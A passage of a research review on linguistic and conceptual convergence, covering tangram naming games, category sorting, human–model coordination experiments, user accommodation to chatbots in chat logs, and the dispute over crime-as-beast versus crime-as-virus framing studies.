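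Ji and colleagues did not compare players from different pairs, so general drift could explain some of this rise. By the final phase, everyone had seen the shapes before, practised describing tangrams and learned from feedback what another person understands. If that led many players to use plain labels such as "man", strangers' descriptions would have become more alike too.

The study's only control was the comparison between repeated and control items. If naming a shape repeatedly changes how partners see it, their descriptions of its lookalikes should converge more than after a single mention. The evidence for this is weak and inconsistently reported. The paper gives the difference as 0.01 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.00, which does not contain the estimate, so one of the signs is probably wrong.

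Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is not significant, but they report a Bayes factor of 15.53 and call it strong evidence of a difference. That figure is almost exactly their posterior probability of 0.94 expressed as odds (0.94 / 0.06 is about 15.7). It appears to be the odds that the difference lies in the predicted direction rather than the opposite one. Such odds are little help in judging whether there is any difference worth mentioning.

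Even a clearer result would have been hard to interpret, because the partners also discussed the control items, though only once. One exchange about a shape may be enough to change how people describe similar shapes, or drift may have caused most of the change in both conditions.

The link with visual resemblance is better evidence of transfer. The more a shape looked like its counterpart in the game, the more a player's final description of it resembled what they had said during the game. The similarity between descriptions rose fastest among the shapes that looked most alike. Ji and colleagues expected roughly this pattern from a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, under which people apply what they have learned about one thing to another less and less as the two become less alike.

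A player might give similar shapes similar names without having learned anything from a partner. But Ji and colleagues also found that, after the game, agreement between partners depended more strongly than before on how closely a shape resembled the one they had discussed. A general drift towards simpler descriptions would not obviously produce that pattern.

Both results are harder to interpret because the paper describes one of the ten threads as three identical tangrams, although it also says that all the shapes in a game were unique. Partners who discussed one of three identical tangrams would in effect have discussed the thread's transfer items. If the averages include that thread, a rise of 0.2 there would add 0.02 to the ten-thread average, which is most of the 0.03.

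People already have names for most of what they discuss with an assistant, so it also matters whether transfer is limited to things that are hard to name. Partners described easily named shapes more similarly from the start, but Ji and colleagues found no sign that the rise in similarity was larger or smaller for these shapes. In an earlier pilot with 52 pairs, however, players carried over more of their improvement in accuracy to new shapes that were easy to name, so the question is still open.

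Ben was also going to read Ana's final descriptions, so she had good reason to write "monk" if that word had worked with him before. She could reuse it for a similar shape without changing how she would group the shapes for herself. An earlier experiment cited by Ji and colleagues found that partners' private labels also converged, but those labels were for objects they had discussed. A task with no reader and no words would be a better test of Ana's own categories.

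### Sorting the pieces after building a model

Markman and Makin (1998) used such a task in *Referential communication and category acquisition*, where they proposed that people's categories are coherent partly because people need to make clear to one another what they are talking about. According to *Mind Melds* (Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2024), pairs of participants built LEGO models, some with spoken instructions about which piece to take next and some without talking. Afterwards the participants sorted the pieces by similarity.

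Participants who had talked agreed more closely about which pieces belonged together than those who had built the same models in silence. Markman and Makin concluded that communication "synchronized the category structures of different people". It also drew people's attention to what the pieces had in common, and to differences related to those shared features. Someone asking for a particular white hinge needs to notice that it is a hinge and how it differs from the other hinges.

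The sorting task did not require anyone to repeat a phrase, which makes it stronger evidence about categories than a description written for a partner. However, participants sorted pieces they had just handled, so the task tested carryover, not transfer to new objects. Suffill and colleagues also point out that the groups differed in several ways. Members of one group had agreed on what words referred to, but they had also interacted and worked on a joint task, and any of these might have made them sort alike.

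Their own experiments removed the interaction. In the first, 129 students sorted irregular shapes that fell into two visibly different families. Before sorting, some students did a matching exercise in which they heard a nonsense word with each shape, "talp" for one family and "gek" for the other. Others did the same exercise but heard white noise instead of the words. A third group went straight to sorting.

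Students who had heard the words arranged the shapes more similarly to one another than the other students did. The average correlation between one student's arrangement and those of the rest of the group was 0.20 with words, 0.12 with noise and 0.11 with no exercise. In a second experiment, with 122 people and shapes based on circles and squares, the figures were 0.35, 0.27 and 0.21. The words seem to have increased agreement by making the two families more distinct. Students who had heard them placed shapes from the same family closer together, relative to their distance from the other family, and in the first experiment this accounted for the whole difference in agreement.

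So people who never meet can sort things more alike because they have heard the same labels. An assistant that gives thousands of users the same word for the same kind of trouble could have a similar effect without forming a pact with any of them. But "talp" and "gek" marked a division that anyone could see, whereas "burnout" covers cases that look quite different. In an earlier study with photographs of mountains, which Suffill and colleagues describe as more meaningful material, labels made people sort more alike only if those people were trying to coordinate.

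### How groups settle on categories

Categories can also spread through a network of people who talk to one partner at a time. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, studied this with 1,480 people and a continuum of 1,500 shapes, each slightly different from the next. Like the colour spectrum, the continuum had no natural boundaries.

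In each round, a speaker saw three shapes, one of them highlighted, and typed a label of at most six characters for it. A hearer who saw the same three shapes in a different order then had to pick the shape the speaker had labeled. Each player earned 10 cents for a correct choice and lost 1 cent for a wrong one. The program never showed anyone the same shape twice, so a player who used "crab" in two rounds had put two different shapes in one category.

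Some participants played with the same partner for the whole hour, and others met a random member of a group of 6, 8, 24 or 50 in each round. There were 80 pairs and 15 groups of each size. The pairs ended up with very different systems and shared only 6% of their labels with other pairs. Groups of 50 shared 50% of their labels with other groups of that size, and the researchers detected no difference in where these groups drew the boundaries along the continuum.

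Guilbeault and colleagues explain this by how often people came up with each label independently. "Crab" and "bunny" occurred to many participants, so in a large group enough people suggested them for the labels to catch on. A pair might easily settle on something odd and stick to it. Even when someone in a pair suggested "crab", the pair often didn't adopt it. Giving pairs more rounds only entrenched the differences between pairs.

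The researchers also tested whether they could make an unusual label win. In six groups of 24, they trained 37% of the members to say "sumo" for the shapes that other groups called "crab". "Sumo" beat "crab" in all six groups, though participants had proposed "crab" in each. "Sumo" covered the same stretch of the continuum, so this shows that a persistent minority can change a category's name, but not whether it can also move the category's boundaries.

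An assistant used by many people is a little like those trained members, since it can suggest the same uncommon label to everyone. But the participants were paid to coordinate, and Guilbeault and colleagues measured their categories from the labels they used while playing, so a player could say "sumo" for an hour to earn money and go back to "crab" when sorting the shapes alone.

### When one partner is a model

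The partners in all of these games were human. Recent experiments suggest that language models often don't take part in the same kind of exchange. Wang and colleagues had 45 pairs of AI agents play a tangram game over 905 rounds and compared the results with recordings of 42 human pairs. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, which can process both images and text.

The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds and the people in 99.8%. By late in the session, human partners had cut their descriptions to about 30% of the original length, while the agents' descriptions stayed at about 90%. People settled on labels like "the batman", but the agents kept producing descriptions such as "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

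On average, almost 98% of the agents' turns contained wording that both partners used, compared with about a fifth of turns in the human games. Wang and colleagues then carried out the check missing from the study by Ji and colleagues. They built mismatched pairs by combining rounds from different games in which players described the same shape at a similar point. Shared wording almost disappeared in the mismatched human pairs but stayed at about 98% in the agent pairs, so almost none of the agents' alignment came from what a particular pair had said to each other.

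The agents' long turns explain part of this, because a message of about 59 words is bound to overlap with another about the same shape. The agents also had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions, since a game stopped as soon as one of them gave away the answer. They mentioned each shape 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for the human pairs. But people had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention, and the agents barely had.

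*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired people with AI agents, which Wang and colleagues did not do. One partner described 12 baskets with no obvious names, and the other had to put them in the right order. The partners chatted freely by text and repeated the task four times with the same baskets. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points per round for human pairs. It fell by about 15 points per round when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, and showed no clear trend when a person described them to the model.

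When the model gave the descriptions, its wording for a given basket also overlapped less and less from one round to the next, so the human partner had no stable name to adopt. By contrast, the scripted chatbot in the mug-and-cup experiment used one word throughout, and people adopted that word. Zeng and colleagues also describe a tangram experiment by Jones and colleagues (2026) with 50 rounds per pair. Pairs of people and pairs of models improved, but mixed pairs did poorly even when the model had instructions to write more like a human.

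These results show how well partners coordinate during a game, but not what happens to the person's own categories afterwards. Testing that would take something like Ji and colleagues' transfer items, given to people who had been talking with a model. Poor coordination does not rule out influence, because a person can adopt a model's way of describing things even if the model doesn't adapt to anyone.

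The mismatched comparison is also harder to interpret if a model describes a problem in much the same way to everyone. Suppose Ruth and a nurse in another city both hear about resilience from the same assistant, and both start to see exhaustion as a personal problem. Ruth's later account of the exhausted teacher would be as close to the other nurse's conversation as to her own. A researcher who subtracted one score from the other would find no difference, although both women had changed. To detect the assistant's effect on them, the researcher would also need a comparison group of people who had not talked to it.

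## Whether users take up the model's language in real chat logs

Real chat logs let researchers check whether users take up the model's language when users choose the topics and nobody scripts the model's replies. In the naming games, researchers chose the topic, and in the mug-and-cup experiment they also chose the chatbot's words.

WildChat, the best-known public log, contains chats that users agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models through the website Hugging Face. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used a version with about a million conversations, all with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, to test whether users and ChatGPT pick up each other's wording. Blevins kept conversations of two to ten exchanges and sampled up to 5,000 in each of eight languages.

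### How closely a reply follows the turn before it

Blevins scored each side with a formula from earlier research on film dialogue:

convergence = P(reply has the feature | partner's turn had it) − P(reply has the feature)

The feature can be a single noun or a class of words, such as negations. The first term is the share of replies that contain the feature, counting only replies to turns that also contain it. The second is the share among all replies. A positive score means people use the feature more than usual just after their partner has used it.

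Suppose 60 of 1,000 user messages contain "strategy", a share of 0.06. Of the 1,000 messages, 200 come right after a ChatGPT message that uses the word, and 40 of those 200 contain it, a share of 0.20. The users' convergence score for "strategy" is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14.

For English, Blevins averaged the scores of the 100 most common nouns that have at least one synonym, so that the speaker could have chosen another word. The other measure averaged nine classes of function words, which are small grammatical words such as "the", "of", "I" and "not". People use these largely without thinking about them. For comparison, Blevins scored two collections of conversations between people: everyday dialogues written by learners of English, and online chats in which volunteers helped people with the Ubuntu operating system. These are the English results from Blevins:

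| Who is replying | Nouns | Function words (average) | Negations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to users | .442 | .068 | .213 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | .141 | .035 | .081 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .132 | .036 | −.005 |
| People asking for Ubuntu help | .104 | .022 | .012 |
| Ubuntu volunteers | .103 | .020 | .011 |

On average, users were 14 percentage points more likely than usual to use a noun just after ChatGPT had used it. The increase was 10 to 13 points between people, and 44 points for ChatGPT after a user had used the noun. ChatGPT also scored higher than its users in the other seven languages. Users followed ChatGPT clearly more than people followed each other only on negations. Blevins concludes that people accommodate a language model as they would another person.

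The similar scores are weaker evidence for that than they look, because a shared topic can produce the same score as influence. Suppose the 200 messages in the example all come from conversations about marketing. ChatGPT uses "strategy" in every turn of those conversations and nowhere else, while users use it in a fifth of their messages regardless of what ChatGPT says. The score is still 0.14, although no user has picked up the word from ChatGPT. Blevins's list of English nouns includes "code", "game" and "market", which people mostly use because of what they are discussing. Conversations between people have topics too, so comparing them with the ChatGPT conversations removes some of this problem, but nobody knows how much.

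Length also affects the scores, because the formula depends only on whether a word appears. In a later set of WildChat conversations, the median user message had 18 words and the median reply 271. A reply of 271 words to a question about code has many more chances to include "code" than a follow-up of 18 words, so part of the gap between .442 and .141 probably comes from length. For function words, length can instead lower ChatGPT's score. If 98% of its replies contain a preposition anyway, its score for prepositions cannot exceed .02, however closely it follows the user.

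If users slowly absorbed ChatGPT's way of writing, their scores might rise as a conversation went on. Blevins fitted 32 trends, one for each combination of speaker, language and type of word. Ten differed significantly from flat, some rising and some falling. For example, Russian-speaking users followed ChatGPT's use of function words more with each turn, while Portuguese-speaking users followed it less.

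A user can accumulate borrowed words even when the score stays flat. If Ruth takes up a new word from every third reply, her rate of borrowing stays constant, but after thirty replies she has ten new words. Blevins makes the same point about the measure.

### Which side moved

When a user's message resembles the reply before it, the user may have adopted the model's language, or the model may have already adopted the user's. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) call this an identification problem in *Who Accommodates Whom?*. For example, Ruth writes that she is "worn out", the assistant answers that feeling worn out is common among nurses, and she uses the phrase again in her next message. Blevins's formula counts her second "worn out" as convergence towards the assistant, although she used the phrase first.

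There is good evidence that language models adopt the wording of the other speaker in a conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took existing dialogues from three sources, including radio interviews and film scripts, and had language models write one speaker's lines. The other speaker's lines were fixed, so only the model could adapt. They tested sixteen models on each source, and in 79% of these 48 cases the model reused significantly more words from the previous turn than the original human speaker had. Versions trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, generally copied less than versions without this training, though they repeated more names.

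Because of this mirroring, the .141 for users probably overstates how much they took from ChatGPT. If Ruth says "worn out", ChatGPT will often repeat the phrase. But its reply is also much longer than her message, so the rest of the wording must come from elsewhere.

Experimenters can isolate how users adapt by choosing the chatbot's style at random. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Style* with a chatbot that helped people find an embassy on a map. It was warm and encouraging with some participants and brisk with others. They found little sign that people adapted their style overall, and only a few features shifted. However, someone asking for directions has little room to change their tone, and random assignment in the picture game revealed strong uptake of individual words.

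Chen and colleagues tried to separate users' adaptation to the model from the model's adaptation to users, using logs alone. They took 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, each at least five exchanges long, and counted how often each message used ten kinds of function word. They then measured how similar each user message was to the reply just before it, and to a random GPT-4o reply from someone else's conversation. The difference between the two scores shows how much closer the user's function-word use is to their own conversation than to GPT-4o's writing in general. They calculated the same difference for the model's replies.

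The average gap was .037 for users and .068 for the model. The model did most of its adapting at once, as its gap was .171 in its first reply and then settled at the lower level. The users' gap grew by about .004 per turn over ten turns. This growth came entirely from "I" words and "you" words, with effect sizes of 0.14 and 0.22 over the whole period.

This seems to conflict with Blevins, who found no consistent trend across turns. The two studies used different measures, and a steady rate of borrowing could produce both results. Chen and colleagues' trend is also fragile. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of the conversations, and the increase was no longer significant when they left out the first of the ten turns.

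They suggest that users shift towards GPT-4o's habit of seldom saying "I". But in the recorded telephone calls between strangers that they used for comparison, people also said "I" less as the call went on, so some of the decline can be explained without a chatbot. GPT-4o also wrote the random replies, so a general drift towards its habits would make users' language more like those replies too, and leave the gap unchanged.

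A growing gap therefore suggests something particular to each conversation, such as a role-play in which both sides speak more and more as their characters. The gap grew most in a mixed group of conversations that included role-play and casual chat, and did not grow in conversations about code. Only 22 of the 1,319 conversations were requests for advice like Ruth's, too few to show a trend either way.

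Wording and meaning can also move in different directions. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference abstract on 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that users and the AI converged in meaning in about 77% of cases but diverged in wording in about 57%, and it describes the accommodation as led by the AI. A study that counted only words would miss the convergence in meaning. However, a user and an AI that stay on one subject will tend to converge in meaning anyway, so the 77% figure does not measure influence.

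### Individual change and new arrivals

Ruth's story takes place over six weeks, and a single conversation is too short to show that kind of change. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the remaining users would be new to it. They divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first part with the last.

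Individual users' messages became 6% to 10% more complex, measured by average sentence length. Across all Copilot users, complexity rose about three times as much over the same months, mostly because people who joined later wrote more complex messages from the start.

Suppose a service has 100 users in April who average 10 words per sentence. By September the same people average 10.8 words, a rise of 8%. Another 100 users have joined by then, and they have averaged 14 words since their first day. If everyone writes the same number of sentences, the overall average in September is (10.8 + 14) / 2 = 12.4 words, a rise of 24%. Someone with only the monthly averages might conclude that the chatbot had made people's sentences 24% longer, although the original users' sentences grew by only 8% and the new users' sentences did not change.

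This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who belongs to the group. It can even reverse a trend. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, found that the average comment on Reddit grew shorter over the years. But among users who joined in the same year, comments grew longer after an initial drop. The overall average fell because users who joined later wrote shorter comments.

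People who leave can distort an average too. Barbosa and colleagues found that Reddit users seemed to post more the longer they stayed only because less active users had dropped out. Similarly, if people who dislike an assistant's therapeutic language stop using the assistant, the remaining users will on average sound more like it, even though none of them has changed.

Comparing heavy users with light users can also mislead. On Copilot, the two groups differed from the beginning, and the differences between them were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. If a survey found that daily users say "burnout" more often than occasional users, the daily users may have already said it more often before they first used the chatbot.

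Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that users' habits are "sticky", based on features such as sentence length, the kinds of task people brought and whether they completed them. Ruth could replace "worn out" with "burnout" without affecting any of these. Hicke and Tomlinson also point out that an average can stay level while different people change in opposite directions.

Over longer periods, people do change what they use a chatbot for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations over about three years. The share of conversations in which people express themselves, rather than ask for information or hand over a task, grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. It also grew within individual users.

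The participants were paid online workers willing to share their chat histories, so the figures may not hold for other people. The change still matters for Ruth because people who describe their feelings, as she does, give the assistant more chances to say what kind of problem they have.

### Early phrasing that becomes habit

Some habits form within the first few conversations. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed the opening messages of 139,535 WildChat sessions by 7,955 users. Their version of the data separates what a person asks for from the phrasing around it. In "please help me write a template email", the template email is the request and "please help me" is part of the phrasing.

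Long-term users kept bringing new kinds of request, about two for every three sessions. But after about five sessions, the average user had two to four ways of phrasing requests and rarely added another.

People also tended to reuse words from those first sessions. Those who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in about 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. For "help", the figures were 17% and 1%. Across the 13 words and phrases that Zhu and colleagues tested, people who used one early were roughly 6 to 49 times as likely as others to use it later.

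Another explanation is that polite people say "please" both early and late. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out with a statistical model that gives each user a personal tendency to say each word, and they still found a large effect of early use. But a user's early use of "please" and their lifelong politeness are both fixed before the later sessions begin, so data from those sessions cannot separate their effects, however the model divides up the variation. Zhu and colleagues say that their data cannot support causal claims.

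The comparison between users bears more directly on whether people take up the model's language. Each person's openings became more like their own earlier ones, but different people's openings stayed about as far apart as before. If everyone were absorbing ChatGPT's way of writing, their phrasing should have grown more alike over time.

That is evidence against a general drift towards ChatGPT's manner, but only in the phrasing around a request. If Ruth began a chat with "please help me recover from burnout", this analysis would examine "please help me" and treat "recover from burnout" as part of the request. Her idea of the problem could change without affecting how politely she asked for help.

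Early settling like this would be hard to detect in the Copilot results. For someone active on 40 days, the first quarter covers ten days, so the starting average would mostly hide any change over the first three or four conversations. The small changes Hicke and Tomlinson found are therefore compatible with a quick adjustment at the beginning.

Switching to a new model may weaken these habits. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their phrasing had become repetitive by their last sessions with GPT-3.5, and it differed noticeably in their first sessions with GPT-4. Some of them may have switched because they had a different kind of task, which would also change how they phrased their requests.

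WildChat is imperfect for following individuals. It identifies people by a scrambled version of their internet address, so one person may appear as several users, and several people in a household may appear as one. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that its users resemble the most active Copilot users more than typical ones, and do a lot of programming and creative writing. They analysed an enlarged version of WildChat with about 3.2 million conversations, 39% of which repeated a template, such as instructions to label the names in a document. Most of these templated conversations date from after the period that Zhu and colleagues studied, but they show that a "user" in a log may be a program.

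### Before the first message and outside the chat

Chat logs don't record how people talk away from the chatbot. A user may write "burnout" to the assistant because the word gets useful answers, but still tell her colleagues that she is worn out. Or she may keep typing "worn out" in the chat but write "burnout" in an email to her manager. A researcher relying on the log would infer uptake in the first case and none in the second, even though only in the second did she use the word outside the chat.

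The opening message of a new chat comes closest to filling this gap. Ruth writes it before the assistant has said anything that evening, so if she stops mentioning staffing in her openings over six weeks, the latest reply cannot be the direct cause. That would be some evidence that staffing comes to mind less readily. But she may instead have learned that the assistant has little to offer on rotas.

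Logs also lack a baseline from before the person first used a chatbot. If phrasing settles within five sessions, a log that starts in the second month of use misses most of the change. A newcomer to Copilot in April 2024 could have been using ChatGPT for more than a year, and WildChat records only what people did on one website. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's complete histories are better because they go back to each account's first conversation, but the person may already have read plenty of AI-written text by then.

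Researchers could use emails or forum posts that people wrote before their first chat as an earlier baseline, if those people agreed to share them. Later emails from the same people would show whether a word had spread beyond the chat. Neither comparison would show how Ruth's language would have changed without an assistant, since she could have learned the word from a hospital campaign about burnout in the same six weeks. Estimating that change requires a control group, ideally in a randomised trial lasting several weeks.

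## How describing crime as a beast or a virus changes the remedies people propose

Framing experiments can supply the comparison that chat logs lack, because researchers randomly assign the description of a problem that each person reads. A frame is a description that selects some features of a situation and so suggests what the problem is. "Two nurses short on most nights" and "low resilience" could describe the same month on Ruth's ward, but they suggest different remedies. In one well-known series of experiments, researchers changed how a report described crime and then asked readers what the city should do about it.

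### Equivalent wordings and different emphasis

Some framing studies compare two descriptions that are logically equivalent. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students about a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% preferred the certain option.

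Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% preferred the certain option, although saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die. The wording changed how people felt about the risk, but both groups were still choosing how to fight a disease.

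Other studies emphasise different features of a situation. In *Framing Theory* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman cite a survey about whether to let a hate group hold a political rally. 85% of people were in favour when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence. The two introductions raise different considerations, and a reasonable person could care about both.

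Emphasis is closer to categorisation because it can change what kind of event people think the rally is. Someone who thinks of it as speech will ask whether the group has a right to be heard, while someone who thinks of it as a threat to public order will ask about crowds and police. An assistant that talks to Ruth about resilience could similarly influence her by drawing her attention to other features of her situation. But a yes-or-no answer about the rally can't show whether people recategorised it or merely remembered that rallies can turn violent.

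### One word in a report about crime

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked whether people who read that crime is a beast would propose different remedies from people who read that it is a virus.

In a first study, 28 people described how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. People who imagined the virus wanted to find its source, stop its spread and teach residents better hygiene. Those who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If people reason about crime through the metaphor, calling crime a virus should lead them towards causes and prevention, and calling it a beast should lead them towards catching and punishing criminals.

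In the first experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the others read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote, in their own words, what Addison needed to do to reduce crime.

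Two coders, who did not know which version a student had read, classed each answer as reform or enforcement. Reform included looking for root causes, fixing the economy and improving schools. Enforcement included more police, harsher penalties and new jails. An answer with three reforms and one enforcement measure scored a full point for reform, while an evenly balanced answer scored half a point for each. The coders left out the 6% of answers that suggested nothing. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

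Enforcement made up 74% of the answers after "beast" and 56% after "virus".

The first experiment changed several words. The second, with 253 Americans recruited online, changed only one noun. The crime report opened with either "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison" or the same sentence with "virus". In the "beast" group, 71% of answers favoured enforcement, compared with 54% in the "virus" group. The 17-point difference is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 29 points.

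When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked participants which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% in the first experiment and 7% in the second named the metaphor. Most chose the crime statistics, which were the same for everyone. Leaving out the people who named the metaphor did not change the results. Whether influence is worse when people don't notice it is a moral question, and we can't answer it from these figures.

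The words "beast" and "virus" seem to have affected people's proposals only when they described crime. In a third experiment, people gave a synonym for one of the words and then read a report that used neither. Both groups proposed enforcement at nearly the same rate (64% and 65%).

It is less clear what the metaphors changed. *Metaphor and Memory*, by Cox and Thibodeau, describes a pilot study in which people judged drug use a better example of a crime virus and murder a better example of a crime beast. Readers of the "beast" report may therefore have pictured murderers and asked for more police, without changing their view of crime in general. That would be a change in which crimes come to mind, which is closer to salience than to categorisation.

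The metaphor also affected what people wanted to find out next. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked another 178 people to choose one of four topics to investigate before advising the city: schools and youth programmes, the economy, the police force, or prisons. Of those who had read "beast", 40% chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read "virus".

A small initial effect could grow in this way. If Ruth sees her exhaustion as a matter of resilience, she will ask the assistant how to recover faster rather than what the safe staffing rules are, and each answer will give her more ideas about resilience. The experiment stopped at the first choice, so it did not test whether the effect grows.

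The effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report. In that case, 31% of the "beast" group and 36% of the "virus" group favored police or prisons. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that an early metaphor shapes how people understand whatever follows. For example, the report said the city's "defense systems" had weakened, which can suggest guards and fences to one reader and an immune system to another.

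In a chat, Ruth usually describes her week before the assistant names the problem. The assistant's frame comes after those facts, as in the version of the report that had no effect, but before everything she tells it later.

### What an open answer can show

An agree–disagree item might not have shown these differences, just as Ruth's rating of staffing levels didn't show the change in her. Suppose two people both give 80 out of 100 to "Addison should hire more police" and to "Addison should improve its schools". When a researcher asks what Addison should do, one writes about patrols and the other about schools, because they have different ideas of what has gone wrong.

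A researcher could ask Ruth what would help the exhausted nurses on her ward, and code whether her answer would change the staffing or the nurses themselves. She would have written "two more nurses on nights" in March, but might write "learning to switch off after a shift" in May.

Open answers can be hard to interpret, because leaving out a remedy does not mean rejecting it, and the same remedy can belong to different categories. In the one-word experiment, 81 people suggested only more police, which the coders had classed as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had expected this answer because it was the most common one in the first experiment, so they also asked everyone what the role of a police officer in Addison was. Some people described catching and punishing criminals, while others described deterring crime, educating young people or acting as a role model.

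When the coders used these descriptions to reclassify the answers about police, enforcement fell to 59% after "beast" and 37% after "virus", and the gap widened from 17 to 22 points. An answer from Ruth such as "more time off" would need a follow-up question too, because she might mean that nurses should look after themselves better or that the hospital should hire enough people to cover their leave.

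Giving people a list of options can also change what they choose. In the experiment with four topics, 70% of people chose schools or the economy, whereas only 38% of the free-text answers in the one-word experiment favoured reform. The two experiments also asked different questions, the first about what to investigate and the second about what to do. Still, someone who might not have thought of schools may recognise them as a good idea when they appear on a list.

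### Four experiments that found no effect

Later research mostly gave people a list of remedies. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) had people choose among five: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, better education with after-school programmes, welfare and jobs, and neighbourhood watches with community outreach. They again reported an effect of the metaphor.

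Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers used the same five measures in four experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). The first experiment was in Dutch, had 253 participants and was about the real city of Almere. The other three were about Addison and had 259, 252 and 1,026 American participants.

They added a version of the report that called crime a "problem". They also wrote versions without the other phrases that might support the metaphor, such as "in good shape" and "succumbed". Participants ranked the five measures, and the researchers scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many enforcement measures they had placed in their top two.

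In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". The metaphor had no significant effect in any of the four experiments, with or without the supporting phrases.

Reading about crime seemed to matter more than how the report described it. In the first two experiments, people ranked the measures both before and after reading the report. Their average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whichever description they read. Some of this rise may be due to a change in the question, which was about a country's top ten cities before the report and about one city with fast-rising crime afterwards.

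The experiments by Steen and colleagues are good evidence against a large effect of metaphor on how people rank remedies. The biggest experiment also had more than the 967 participants they calculated they would need for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. But they gave participants the remedies to rank, so they did not retest whether a metaphor changes which remedies people think of unaided.

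### The dispute over neighbourhood watches

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that a change in public opinion had hidden the effect. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watches as enforcement. In 2011, 35 people had rated this option at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but in 2014 a new group of 242 people rated it at 37. The option combined neighbourhood watches with community outreach, so people could easily see it as either reform or enforcement.

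Counting this option as reform reversed the result. In the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues, 350 people read the original report with one of the two metaphors. Those who read "virus" were 6 percentage points more likely than those who read "beast" to put an enforcement measure first under the old coding, but 5 points less likely under the new coding. Thibodeau and Boroditsky repeated the experiment with 526 new participants and found a similar 5-point difference.

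The recoded result is weaker than it looks. In the two samples together, 34.0% of people chose an enforcement measure first after "beast" and 29.6% did after "virus". A simple comparison of those shares gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the difference could be due to chance. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's significant result comes from a model that adjusts for age, sex and politics, and lets the metaphor's effect differ between men and women. On the usual reading of such a model, the reported effect is the one for women, and the effect for men is almost exactly zero.

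The choices are better evidence, because no one has to code them. In the combined data, the metaphor changed which of the five measures people put first (p = 0.003). The main difference was in neighbourhood watches, which 32% chose after "virus" and 20% after "beast". However, welfare and jobs were somewhat less popular after "virus" (18%) than after "beast" (24%), the opposite of what the theory predicts.

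Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave another 521 people a choice between patrols and education, to avoid the disputed option. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read that crime was a beast and 53.4% of those who read that it was a virus. The reported p-value of 0.039 appears to come from testing whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08 and a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1 to 16 percentage points.

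This table shows the percentage of people who favoured enforcement in the main experiments:

| Experiment | People | How they answered | After "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several words changed | 455 | In their own words | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word changed | 246 | In their own words | 71% | 54% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, what to investigate | 178 | Four options | 40% | 22% |
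| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment, original report | 350 | Five options, watches counted as enforcement | 52% | 58% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, those 350 people and 526 new ones | 876 | Five options, watches counted as reform | 34% | 30% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, patrols or education | 521 | Two options | 61% | 53% |

The two teams also disagreed about the "problem" version, which Steen and colleagues had meant as a neutral baseline. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people thought crime sounded much less severe when it was called a "problem" than when it was called a "beast" or a "virus", so the versions differed in more than metaphor. A study of Ruth would face the same difficulty, because "worn out", "burnt out" and "short-staffed" each suggest something about the cause. With random assignment, researchers can still compare the effects of two descriptions without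 deciding whether either is neutral.

### How much of the effect remains

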